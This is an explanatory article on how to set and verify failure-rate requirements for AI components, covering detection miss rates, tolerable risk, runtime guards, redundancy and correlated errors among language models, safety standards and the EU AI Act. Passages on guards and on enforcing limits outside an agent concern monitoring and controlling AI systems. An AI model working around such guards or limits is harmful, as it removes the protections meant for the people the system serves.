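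The larger problem is that misses are not independent. They cluster in consecutive images, as they did for the car's pedestrian detector. Suppose glare hides the sign in all 12 images on 1 approach in 100, and the network misses the sign in about 9.1% of images on the other approaches. Its average miss rate is 10%, as required, but it fails to confirm at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the allowance.

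Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that he uses the formula only to set the requirements and that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic sequences of images. This is reasonable if they test the limit per sign directly. But passing the 90% test cannot show that the system is safe enough, because the network in the glare example meets the requirement per image and breaks the one per sign.

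The same problem affects how much test data is needed. Pai calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent samples to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true rate by more than 0.012. About 2,200 approaches would supply that many images, but far fewer independent ones.

### Why a model's scores do not answer the safety question

Delseny and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to machine-learning engineers and safety assessors using probability differently. Engineers usually report the share of examples in a dataset that a model gets wrong, while assessors want to know how many failures will happen in an hour of real operation. Converting the first figure into the second requires knowing how often the system faces each kind of task. In their white paper's example, a pedestrian detector fails on 1 in 1,000 obstacles. That is 0.06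 failures an hour in a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 in the countryside, where it meets one an hour.

They also need evidence that the dataset resembles the real world. Mathematicians have proved limits on how much worse a model can perform on new examples than on its training data, if both come from the same source. Delseny and colleagues calculate that, for a large neural network, one of these limits would require about 10¹⁵ training examples to guarantee a difference of at most about 10⁻⁵. They conclude that the method is correct in theory but unusable in practice.

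Probabilities can also rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails by testing many relays. They cannot observe enough catastrophic failures of a new aircraft to do the same, so they combine the failure rates of its parts with assumptions about how failures spread. The white paper suggests treating the result as a degree of belief and saying so openly. A third kind of number is the score, such as 0.98, that many classifiers attach to each answer. This score is not the probability that the answer is right unless someone has checked it against real outcomes.

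Common performance scores leave out information that a safety requirement needs. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, is the closest of these scores to a probability of failure on demand, but engineers often calculate it per image, while the requirement concerns the whole encounter. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, so a detector that reports only high-confidence detections can have perfect precision and still miss most pedestrians.

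Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested systems that detect cars using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Each system discarded detections when its uncertainty was above a threshold, and the target limited the average share of false detections among those it kept. They chose thresholds in one condition, such as clear weather, and tried them in another, such as rain. When they treated every frame as independent, some thresholds still met a 1% limit in the new condition, but all of these discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. Each correct detection discarded was a real car that the vehicle's planning software would not have known about. A requirement that limits false detections therefore also needs to limit missed objects.

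An average error can be just as misleading. A detector that places every pedestrian 0.2 metres from their true position has an average error of 0.2 metres. One that is wrong by 0.18 metres for 999 pedestrians and by 20 metres for one has almost the same average error, but is far more dangerous.

Most training methods and overall scores count mistakes without regard to the harm they cause. Delseny and colleagues compare missing a pedestrian, which could be catastrophic, with detecting one who isn't there, which could cause needless hard braking. They discuss a proposal to train models to minimise expected harm by weighting each mistake according to its severity. This would make a model more cautious about the worst mistakes, but each hazard would still need its own limit. If a missed pedestrian is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as needless braking, a model that brakes needlessly 2,000 fewer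 times can miss one more pedestrian and still improve its total score.

An average over different conditions can also hide a high failure rate in one of them. Suppose a detector fails on 0.5 per million demands in dry weather and 10 per million in rain, and 5% of demands occur in rain. Its overall failure rate is just under 1 per million, so it meets a target of 1 per million, but in rain it fails ten times as often as the target allows. Patel and Jung assume that a target applies in every condition where the vehicle may operate, and they argue that passing in one condition is not evidence that a component will pass in another until someone tests it there. In one comparison, the average share of false detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, although a standard score for separating correct detections from false ones did not fall.

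Testing each condition takes a lot of data. Frames from the same recording resemble each other, so the researchers repeated their analysis counting each recording as one unit. Only 5 of 240 comparisons then gave a clear result, all at a 10% limit, which was looser than any of their actual targets.

### Who decides what is tolerable?

Engineers can calculate what a limit implies, but not how many deaths to accept. Rueß and Burton say that what counts as "sufficiently safe" depends heavily on the society that uses the system. Regulators, companies and courts tend to rely on one of three principles: a fixed limit, risk as low as reasonably practicable, or a record no worse than a human's.

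Aviation uses fixed limits, which are easy to divide among components and are the same for every manufacturer, but the numbers are hard to justify. The International Federation of Airworthiness compares a limit of one fatal accident per million hours with a human life of 100 years, or about 876,000 hours. This makes the limit easier to picture, but it does not explain why society should accept that risk rather than half or twice as much. Limits also differ between industries. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹² failures an hour, a thousand times stricter than the aviation target, even though a train can usually stop when something goes wrong.

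A fixed limit can also lead to more deaths by excluding a safer system. Suppose human drivers cause one death per million hours, a driverless car causes one per 2 million, and the limit is one per 10 million. Rejecting the car would leave people with human drivers, who cause twice as many deaths per hour. The limit also gives manufacturers no reason to add even a cheap safety feature to a car that already meets it.

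The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" requires developers to keep making a system safer until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. Rueß and Burton suggest a similar rule for uncertainty, which would require developers to become as confident as they reasonably can in an AI system's behaviour.

The objection is that people can disagree widely about what is reasonable. Suppose a second sensor would cost £200 for each of a million cars and prevent 40 deaths, which is £5 million per death prevented. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor costs two and a half times its benefit, and two honest assessors could disagree about whether that is too much. The developer usually knows most about the costs and also has a reason to overstate them. The principle also gives engineers no number to divide among components, so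 they still have to choose a target before writing a requirement for the detector.

Comparing a system with the humans it would replace seems more natural and can justify modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients. It might also operate where a human could not.

The comparison depends on which humans the developer chooses. If drunk or exhausted drivers account for 10% of driving hours and half of all deaths, a car that only matches the average driver is 1.8 times as dangerous as a sober, rested one. An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. A driverless car could kill fewer people overall but more cyclists, who might reasonably object. And a million cars with the same software can all have the same fault, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

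## How can harm be limited when a component will sometimes fail?

A detector that meets a limit of one failure in a million demands will still fail occasionally, and many learned components fail far more often. Engineers therefore design the rest of the system so that these failures do less harm. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones. A train that breaks down and halts, rather than crashing, has failed safely. The measures that make failures safer can also fail, so each adds its own requirements.

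### Restricting where the system operates

Engineers can keep a system out of conditions it handles badly, for example by letting a car drive itself only on motorways or only in dry weather. The car must then detect when it is leaving the permitted conditions, and engineers need evidence that it does so accurately enough.

The detector in the previous section failed 0.5 times per million demands in dry weather and 10 times per million in rain, where 5% of demands occurred. Suppose its developer forbids driving in rain, and the car recognises rain in time to avoid 90% of those demands. The overall failure rate falls from 0.98 to 0.55 per million. The restriction does not help if conditions change faster than the car can respond. A car that meets a sudden downpour at 110 km/h has left its operating domain, but it must keep driving until it can stop or hand over control.

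Operators can also change the surroundings to suit the system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle on an isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to detect other road users.

### Guards and false alarms

A guard, also called a monitor, is a separate component that checks the learned component while the system runs and blocks or overrides unsafe actions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. AI software flies the drone, conventional navigation equipment tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone strays. The guard uses no machine learning, so engineers can check it by established methods.

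A requirement for a guard has to state what share of dangerous outputs the guard must catch, how quickly it must catch them, and how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose a component gives a wrong output on 2% of demands, and its guard catches 90% of wrong outputs but also flags 5% of correct ones. In 100,000 demands, the guard catches 1,800 of the 2,000 wrong outputs and misses 200. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 correct outputs. The guard therefore reduces undetected errors from 2% of demands to 0.2%, but it interrupts 6.7% of demands, and 73% of those interruptions are false alarms.

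Engineers can usually make a guard stricter or more lenient. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Setting | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs flagged | Undetected errors | Demands interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 1% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Strict | 99% | 30% | 0.02% | 31.4% |

The strict setting is the safest if interruptions are harmless, but it makes the system unavailable for almost a third of demands. The right setting depends on how much harm an interruption does. A chatbot that declines a question wastes a little of the user's time, while a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

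Improving the component reduces undetected errors much more than it reduces interruptions. If the component's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the guard stays on the medium setting, undetected errors fall to 0.02% of demands. The guard still interrupts 5.2% of demands, and about 97% of those interruptions are now false alarms.

A guard can also affect how the rest of the system behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car whose main software finds a manoeuvre that is safe but would trigger the emergency brakes, so it has to choose a worse one.

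### Falling back to a safe state

After a guard intervenes, the system needs a safe state to go to, such as a parked car or a reactor that has shut down. The fallback must reach that state within a set time, using only equipment that the original failure has not disabled.

A fallback can fail because the state it puts the system in is not safe everywhere. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a level crossing. A car can also endanger people without hitting anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

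Nuclear power stations protect the reactor in stages. A control system runs it normally, and a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds while it continues to operate, which avoids unnecessary shutdowns. If those measures are not enough, a separate shutdown system, on which safety depends, stops the reactor.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the main software identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency system would detect an unknown obstacle at the last moment and brake hard. A separate AI safety system could treat the object as an obstacle earlier and change lanes, so the emergency system would not need to act.

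### Deferring to a person

A system can also have a person decide doubtful cases, such as outputs its guard has flagged or tasks on which an AI agent reports low confidence. The person needs enough time, information and skill to make the decision, and there must be enough people to handle all the cases.

With the medium guard setting and the original 2% error rate, a service that handles 10,000 requests a day would send 670 of them to reviewers. At three minutes each, that is 33.5 hours of work a day. If the reviewers approve 10% of the wrong outputs they see, undetected errors would affect 0.38% of requests, compared with 0.2% if the system blocked everything the guard flagged.

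Reviewers may miss more errors when most of the alarms they see are false. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, a problem known as automation bias.

People can also misjudge a situation even when they have the right information in front of them. In 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots associated cabin smoke with the right engine because of how earlier 737s were built, so they shut that engine down. Several instruments showed that the fault was in the left engine. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an AI "co-pilot" would have to recognise both the mechanical fault and the pilots' mistaken belief, and direct their attention to the instruments that contradicted that belief.

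### Limiting actions that cannot be undone

Recovery plans are of little use if the harm is permanent. Developers of an AI agent can require a backup before it deletes files, a delay before a payment leaves the account, or a person's approval for either. Ordinary software outside the agent should enforce these limits, because the agent may not follow a rule that appears only in its instructions.

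Designers may fail to recognise that an action that seems routine, such as sending an email, is irreversible. Nobody can reliably recall an email that contains a customer's medical records. Small permitted actions can also add up. An agent with a limit of £100 per payment could lose £100,000 overnight by making 1,000 payments, so it also needs a limit on the total.

### Redundancy and shared failures

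Engineers often use two or more components, called channels, for the same job. If either of two channels can stop a car, the car fails to brake only when both fail. If each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 in a million.

But some demands may be hard for both channels. Suppose all failures fall on the hardest 1% of demands, where each channel fails one time in ten. Each channel still fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall (0.01 × 0.1). Even if the two fail independently on each hard demand, both fail on 1 in 10,000 demands overall (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). This is a tenth of the failure rate of one channel alone, but a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence across all demands.

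The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let θ be the probability that a channel fails on a particular demand, which is higher for harder demands. If both channels find the same demands hard, the probability that both fail is

E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all demands and Var is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty varies. The term E(θ)² is the answer under independence. Variance is never negative, so varying difficulty can only make the result worse. In the example it adds 0.000099 to 0.000001.

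If the channels tend to fail on different demands, the covariance of their failure probabilities replaces the variance, and it can be negative. A camera that fails only in glare and a radar that fails only near metal barriers would never fail together if glare and barriers never coincided. Engineers therefore prefer channels that work differently over two copies of the same one.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traces the theory of shared failures to Eckhardt and Lee, who argued that different programmers tend to misread the same ambiguous parts of a specification. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested for such failures by having 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch program from the same specification without communicating. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Each program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average,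 but the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with a range of AI coding agents, models and programming languages. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

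Combining programs still helped. Taking the majority answer in every possible group of three reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But 68% of the groups had no failures, so the other 32% must have averaged about 416 each, slightly more than a single program. Voting removed nearly all failures when at most one member of the group had a particular fault, but it could not help when two members shared it.

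Although testing can show that channels fail together, it can rarely show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with two or more failing together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, less than 1/300 of the actual rate.

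Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, offer a way round this problem for some systems. Their first channel is complex and will fail eventually. The second is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. The system can fail only if the first channel fails and the second is imperfect, so

system failure rate ≤ first channel's failure rate × probability that the second channel is imperfect

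Multiplying is valid here because knowing that the second channel is imperfect doesn't help predict when the first will fail. If the first fails once in 10,000 hours and engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the second is imperfect, the system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That chance is an expert judgement, which can be wrong. Burns and Littlewood mention a method for analysing message delays in cars that researchers had "proven" correct in 1994 and manufacturers used in at least 20 million cars before someone found a flaw in 2007. The result is also an average of two very different cases. The system never fails if the simple channel is perfect, but it may fail as often as the first channel alone if the simple channel is imperfect.

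### Do different AI models make the same errors?

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that this helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) evaluated programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems, counting a program as reliable if it passed every test. Taking the majority result from five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent failures would have allowed a reliability of about 0.95. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming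 language or the wording of the prompt.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture, but also when they are more accurate. If accurate models do tend to make the same errors, checking one with another will become less useful as models improve. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors.

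Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They measured how much the writing of 38 models differed by testing how well compression software could shrink pairs of answers together. They compared the models' wrong answers on ten other sets of questions, using a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance. Average agreement was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference to this agreement. The compression measure is only a rough guide because its correlation with shared errors was weak (about −0.2).

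Shared errors can be much more common in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and it cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Consulting all three models therefore adds little to consulting one.

Such overlap weakens a guard that is itself a language model. Suppose the guard is also prone to a third of the component's errors, and catches only 40% of those but 90% of the rest. It would then catch 73% of all errors, and undetected errors in the earlier example would rise from 0.2% to 0.53% of demands.

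### The dependability position

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety should depend on guards that engineers can assure, and as little as possible on trust in the learned component. Assurance here means a justified case that harmful behaviour will be sufficiently rare. They call their approach the dependability perspective, in contrast to the "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards.

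The main argument for pairing an AI with a simple conventional guard is that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so engineers also need to understand how a critical component works. They have that understanding of the guard but not of a large neural network. If the guard is good enough, the system can be safe even when engineers can say very little about the AI.

They also doubt that fixing faults as they appear will make AI safe enough. They cite an example from Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars. One system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000, each appearing once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen essentially all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second, so fixing the faults they have seen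 will barely improve the second system.

There is a strong case for using a simple guard when one exists and can cover the hazard, as with the drone. But engineers can assure only that a guard does what they designed it to do. An emergency braking system that detects only obstacles ahead will not prevent a collision from the side, even if it works perfectly. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this limit, citing a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories.

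### Tasks without a simple guard

To check whether a car's planned path is safe, a guard needs the positions of any pedestrians. If it gets them from the car's main perception software, it will miss any pedestrian the software misses. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the software's prediction would have lacked the information it needed to intervene.

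A guard with its own sensors avoids this problem, but it needs either crude conventional software, which brakes late and raises false alarms, or another learned component, which is hard to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using both, with a second AI system to reduce how often the crude guard has to act. They claim only modest confidence for the AI layers. Safety would still depend on the crude guard, and only the AI layers could catch any hazard it cannot detect.

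A similar problem arises with language models. Software can check some of a model's outputs without knowing how the model produced them, for example by running code against tests, looking for clashes in a schedule or verifying each step of a formal proof. No comparable program can tell whether a summary of a medical history leaves out something important. Another language model could check the summary, but it might make the same error. Safeguards trained into the original model are even less independent, because they rely on the model's own reading of the text. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such safeguards can help, but not that engineers can establish with confidence how much.

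For these tasks, the dependability position mainly identifies uses to avoid. A developer can use the model where errors do little harm, redesign the task so that software can check the output, or have a qualified person check it. If none of these is possible and an error could kill someone, the position implies that the model should not be used. Someone who favours the trustworthiness perspective could object that this rule, like a fixed limit, can exclude a system that is safer than the people it would replace. That objection holds only if there is good evidence of the system's error rate, which is easier to get when the tolerable rate is 1 in 1,000 than when it is 1 in a billion.

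### Systems with no safe state

An airliner's fallback has to keep the aircraft flying. Suppose an AI flight controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and the limit for losing control is 10⁻⁹ an hour. The monitor and backup together can then fail in at most 1 of every 100,000 AI failures. If the monitor caught only 90% of AI failures, undetected failures would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, 10,000 times the limit, however good the backup was. Even with a perfect monitor, a backup that had to fly for two hours to reach an airport could fail at most about once in 200,000 hours.

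Conventional software already flies airliners, so engineers can still apply the dependability position to an aircraft if a conventional backup can fly and land it. They could then use AI to save fuel or smooth the flight, and switch it off at the first sign of trouble. This approach doesn't work when only the AI can do the task and stopping is dangerous, as with a surgical robot partway through an operation that no surgeon present could finish. The AI itself would then have to meet the safety requirement, and engineers would need direct evidence that it did.

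## Do standards, laws and developers' policies set a number?

Before engineers can show that a component is safe enough, someone has to decide how often it may fail. Industrial safety standards set maximum failure rates for complete safety functions, but their requirements for the software inside those functions are mainly rules about how developers write it. The EU's AI Act, AI standards and the policies of companies that build large models rarely set a maximum failure rate.

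### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems such as railway signals and emergency shutdown equipment. It applies to safety functions, which are actions that prevent a particular accident or limit its harm. IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The function must also reduce the risk of a rupture by a factor of 150, so it may fail on no more than 1 in 150 demands.

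The standard sorts such requirements into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the failure probabilities, and IEC's overview gives the risk reductions.

| Level | Risk reduction | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
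| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability of failure on demand applies to functions that rarely have to act, and the hourly rate to functions that act often or all the time. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, puts the boundary at one demand a year. The two scales roughly agree there. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on 1 in 10 averages 0.1 failures a year, while 10⁻⁵ failures an hour comes to about 0.09 a year.

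Using the wrong column can give a badly wrong answer. The car in the earlier calculation faced 10 demands an hour, and its pedestrian detector could fail on 1 in a million of them. That is 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, the loosest edge of SIL 1. In the per-demand column, the same detector would look stricter than SIL 4.

The level a function needs depends on the tolerable risk and on what other protections are in place. In another of IEC's examples, an accident would kill one person about once every 10 years. A safety function that reduces this risk by a factor of 80, to one death every 800 years, needs only SIL 1. If society would tolerate the accident only once every 8,000 years, the function would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 800, which requires SIL 2. A separate relief valve that stopped nine in ten of these accidents would bring the requirement back to SIL 1.

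HSE also does not let engineers claim fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour for any high-integrity system, however good the design. It gives a typical failure probability of 1 in 10, and 1 in 100 at best, for a person who has to respond to an alarm. A human reviewer who checks an AI system's doubtful outputs would therefore be credited with about as much risk reduction as a SIL 1 function.

### Why software gets a process instead of a rate

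The hourly rates work better for hardware that wears out than for mistakes that people build into a system. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which the main cause was in the specification for 44% and in changes made after the system entered service for another 20%. An engineer who added up the failure rates of the parts would have missed both kinds of cause. According to IEC, safety integrity levels exist because such systematic failures are important.

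Software gets the same level as the safety function it helps perform. The standard recommends development methods for that level but does not require developers to demonstrate the matching failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call this an "apparent oddity" and argue that if the whole function has a numerical limit, the software in it must have one too. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately shown assessors that software met such a limit.

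Leaving out software failures can make a function appear more reliable than it is. Suppose a SIL 2 function may fail on at most 1 in 100 demands, and its hardware fails on 4 in 1,000. If engineers count only the hardware, they in effect assume that the software never fails, and the function passes. But if the software fails on 1 in 100 demands, the function as a whole fails on about 1.4 in 100 and reaches only SIL 1.

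The level applies to the smallest part of the program that developers can show to be separate from the rest. If they cannot separate the safety-related part, the level applies to the whole program. This is awkward for a neural network, because developers usually cannot isolate the part that recognises pedestrians from the part that recognises everything else.

Aviation guidelines do not assign software a failure probability. The main one, DO-178C, also offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its drafters found that the available methods did not give results they could trust.

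Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C and object to the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Earlier runs can also change the chance of success, as when a counter reaches its maximum after 65,535 correct runs and makes the next one fail.

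These examples show that a clean record can mislead, but not that software has no effect on a function's failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood also reject "plugging in the numbers" from past use. They accept a statistical claim only if the future inputs have the same distribution as the past ones, so a record with no leap day in it could not support a claim about a period that includes one. Both sides therefore agree that many claims about software failure rates are unsound, but they disagree about whether sound claims are possible often enough to be worth requiring.

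IEC 61508 itself falls between them. It highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating a SIL 4 system, but acknowledges that testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

Nobody knows how much reliability following a prescribed process produces. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* presents this case in detail, objecting mainly that standards oblige developers to apply the same, often outdated, techniques everywhere. The avionics standard of the time required an expensive form of test coverage whose benefits studies had not confirmed. In 2001 a radiation-therapy machine that US regulators had certified gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses, partly because of poorly engineered software.

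The article recommends that developers instead make a dependability case, which is a form of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a dependability case, developers would state the critical properties, such as that no patient receives an excessive dose, and then argue from evidence that the system has them. An outside assessor should be able to check the argument without filling gaps in it. The article also rejects a single score for dependability, but separate limits for each kind of failure, as in the railway signal example, would meet that objection.

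Aviation regulators do not always accept a strict process as sufficient either. Daniels and Tudor report that the European regulator, EASA, would not rely on it alone to prevent a shared fault from causing a total loss of flight controls. EASA favoured having separate teams write different versions of the software, though Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests this gives less protection than it appears to. European and US regulators were still trying to resolve their differences over this in 2022. A joint committee of the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE was also working on guidance for off-the-shelf and open-source software, including how much credit to give its service history.

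### What the AI standards require

ISO and IEC published their first joint report on AI in safety functions, TR 5469, in 2024. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that established safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

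- Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers technology for which existing standards are not enough, but for which developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III covers technology for which no such methods are known.

A separate scale describes how the system uses the AI. The top level covers AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system, such as a detector that triggers emergency braking. Middle levels cover AI that only diagnoses faults, AI that engineers use as a development tool, and AI that affects safety indirectly, for example by changing how often a plant needs its shutdown system. At the lowest level, the designers have isolated the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function. The AI may keep learning in service only at this level, which is also the only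 one where its class makes no difference.

For Class II, the report calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" but does not supply numerical thresholds. Developers choose desirable properties, find methods for achieving them and derive acceptance criteria, which may include such thresholds. They must then argue that these criteria fit a general principle of tolerable risk, such as "as low as reasonably practicable" or "at least as good as the existing system".

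The boundary between Classes II and III therefore matters a lot, but the report leaves it vague. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into one or the other, while the ordinary code libraries that run them may be Class I. Two assessors could disagree about whether anyone knows how to make the same pedestrian detector safe enough.

The next edition of IEC 61508 will give the classes more weight. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software if developers also meet a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the SILs can apply only to the hardware that runs the software. Buyers could easily misread such a rating. A computer might meet SIL 3 while the neural network on it misses 1 pedestrian in 100, because the rating would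 cover processor breakdowns but not the network's mistakes.

Neither document is final. Voting on the first part of the new IEC 61508 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the whole edition is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still lists the first part of TS 22440, which contains the requirements, as a project. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

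ISO 21448, another standard for car makers, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works correctly but the software cannot interpret an unusual scene. Its goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk" (ISO, 2022). A companion document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that it has met this goal. The manufacturer still has to decide how much risk is unreasonable and defend its choice. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, likewise requires a safety case but sets no general failure rate.

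ISO/IEC 25059, the quality standard that lists maturity and fault tolerance among the parts of reliability, also leaves others to set the target. Users can compare their stated requirements with its list to check that they have not left anything out (ISO/IEC, 2023).

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Failure rate it sets |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition (2010) current, third edition at final vote | A band for each SIL |
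| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft | None in its published scope |
| ISO 21448 | First edition (2022) current, second edition in early draft | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, marked for revision | None |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | First edition (2023) current, second edition in draft | None |

The AI standards have no scale for a model's errors equivalent to the four levels in IEC 61508, so two manufacturers can follow the same standard and aim for very different failure rates. A reasonable argument for leaving the numbers out is that a standard covering both parking assistance and motorway driving could not give one failure rate that suited both. But IEC 61508 covers an even wider range of equipment, and it solves this problem with its four levels and a method for choosing between them.

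### What "appropriate" means in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main safety duties to high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to identify risks and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

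The Act therefore requires providers to have a number but does not specify it. Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants. One allows its software to wrongly reject up to 5% of qualified applicants, and the other allows up to 15%. Among 20,000 qualified applicants, the first could turn away 1,000 and the second 3,000. Each company could define its threshold in advance, test against it and declare the result honestly. The text of the two articles does not settle whether 15% is appropriate.

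The provider decides first. For most uses on the high-risk list, it assesses its own compliance, although national authorities can investigate later and courts may eventually have to interpret the word. European standards bodies are writing standards to support the Act, and a provider that follows an officially recognised one is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. If these standards follow the pattern of the ISO and IEC documents, they will set out how to choose a threshold and leave the choice to providers.

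Nobody has yet had to defend such a choice under the Act. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Capability thresholds for general-purpose models

The companies that build the largest language models have written their own safety policies. These deal mainly with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The policies use capability thresholds, which describe model abilities that would require stronger safeguards.

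The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. The framework defines severe harm partly in numbers, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but does not set a maximum acceptable probability.

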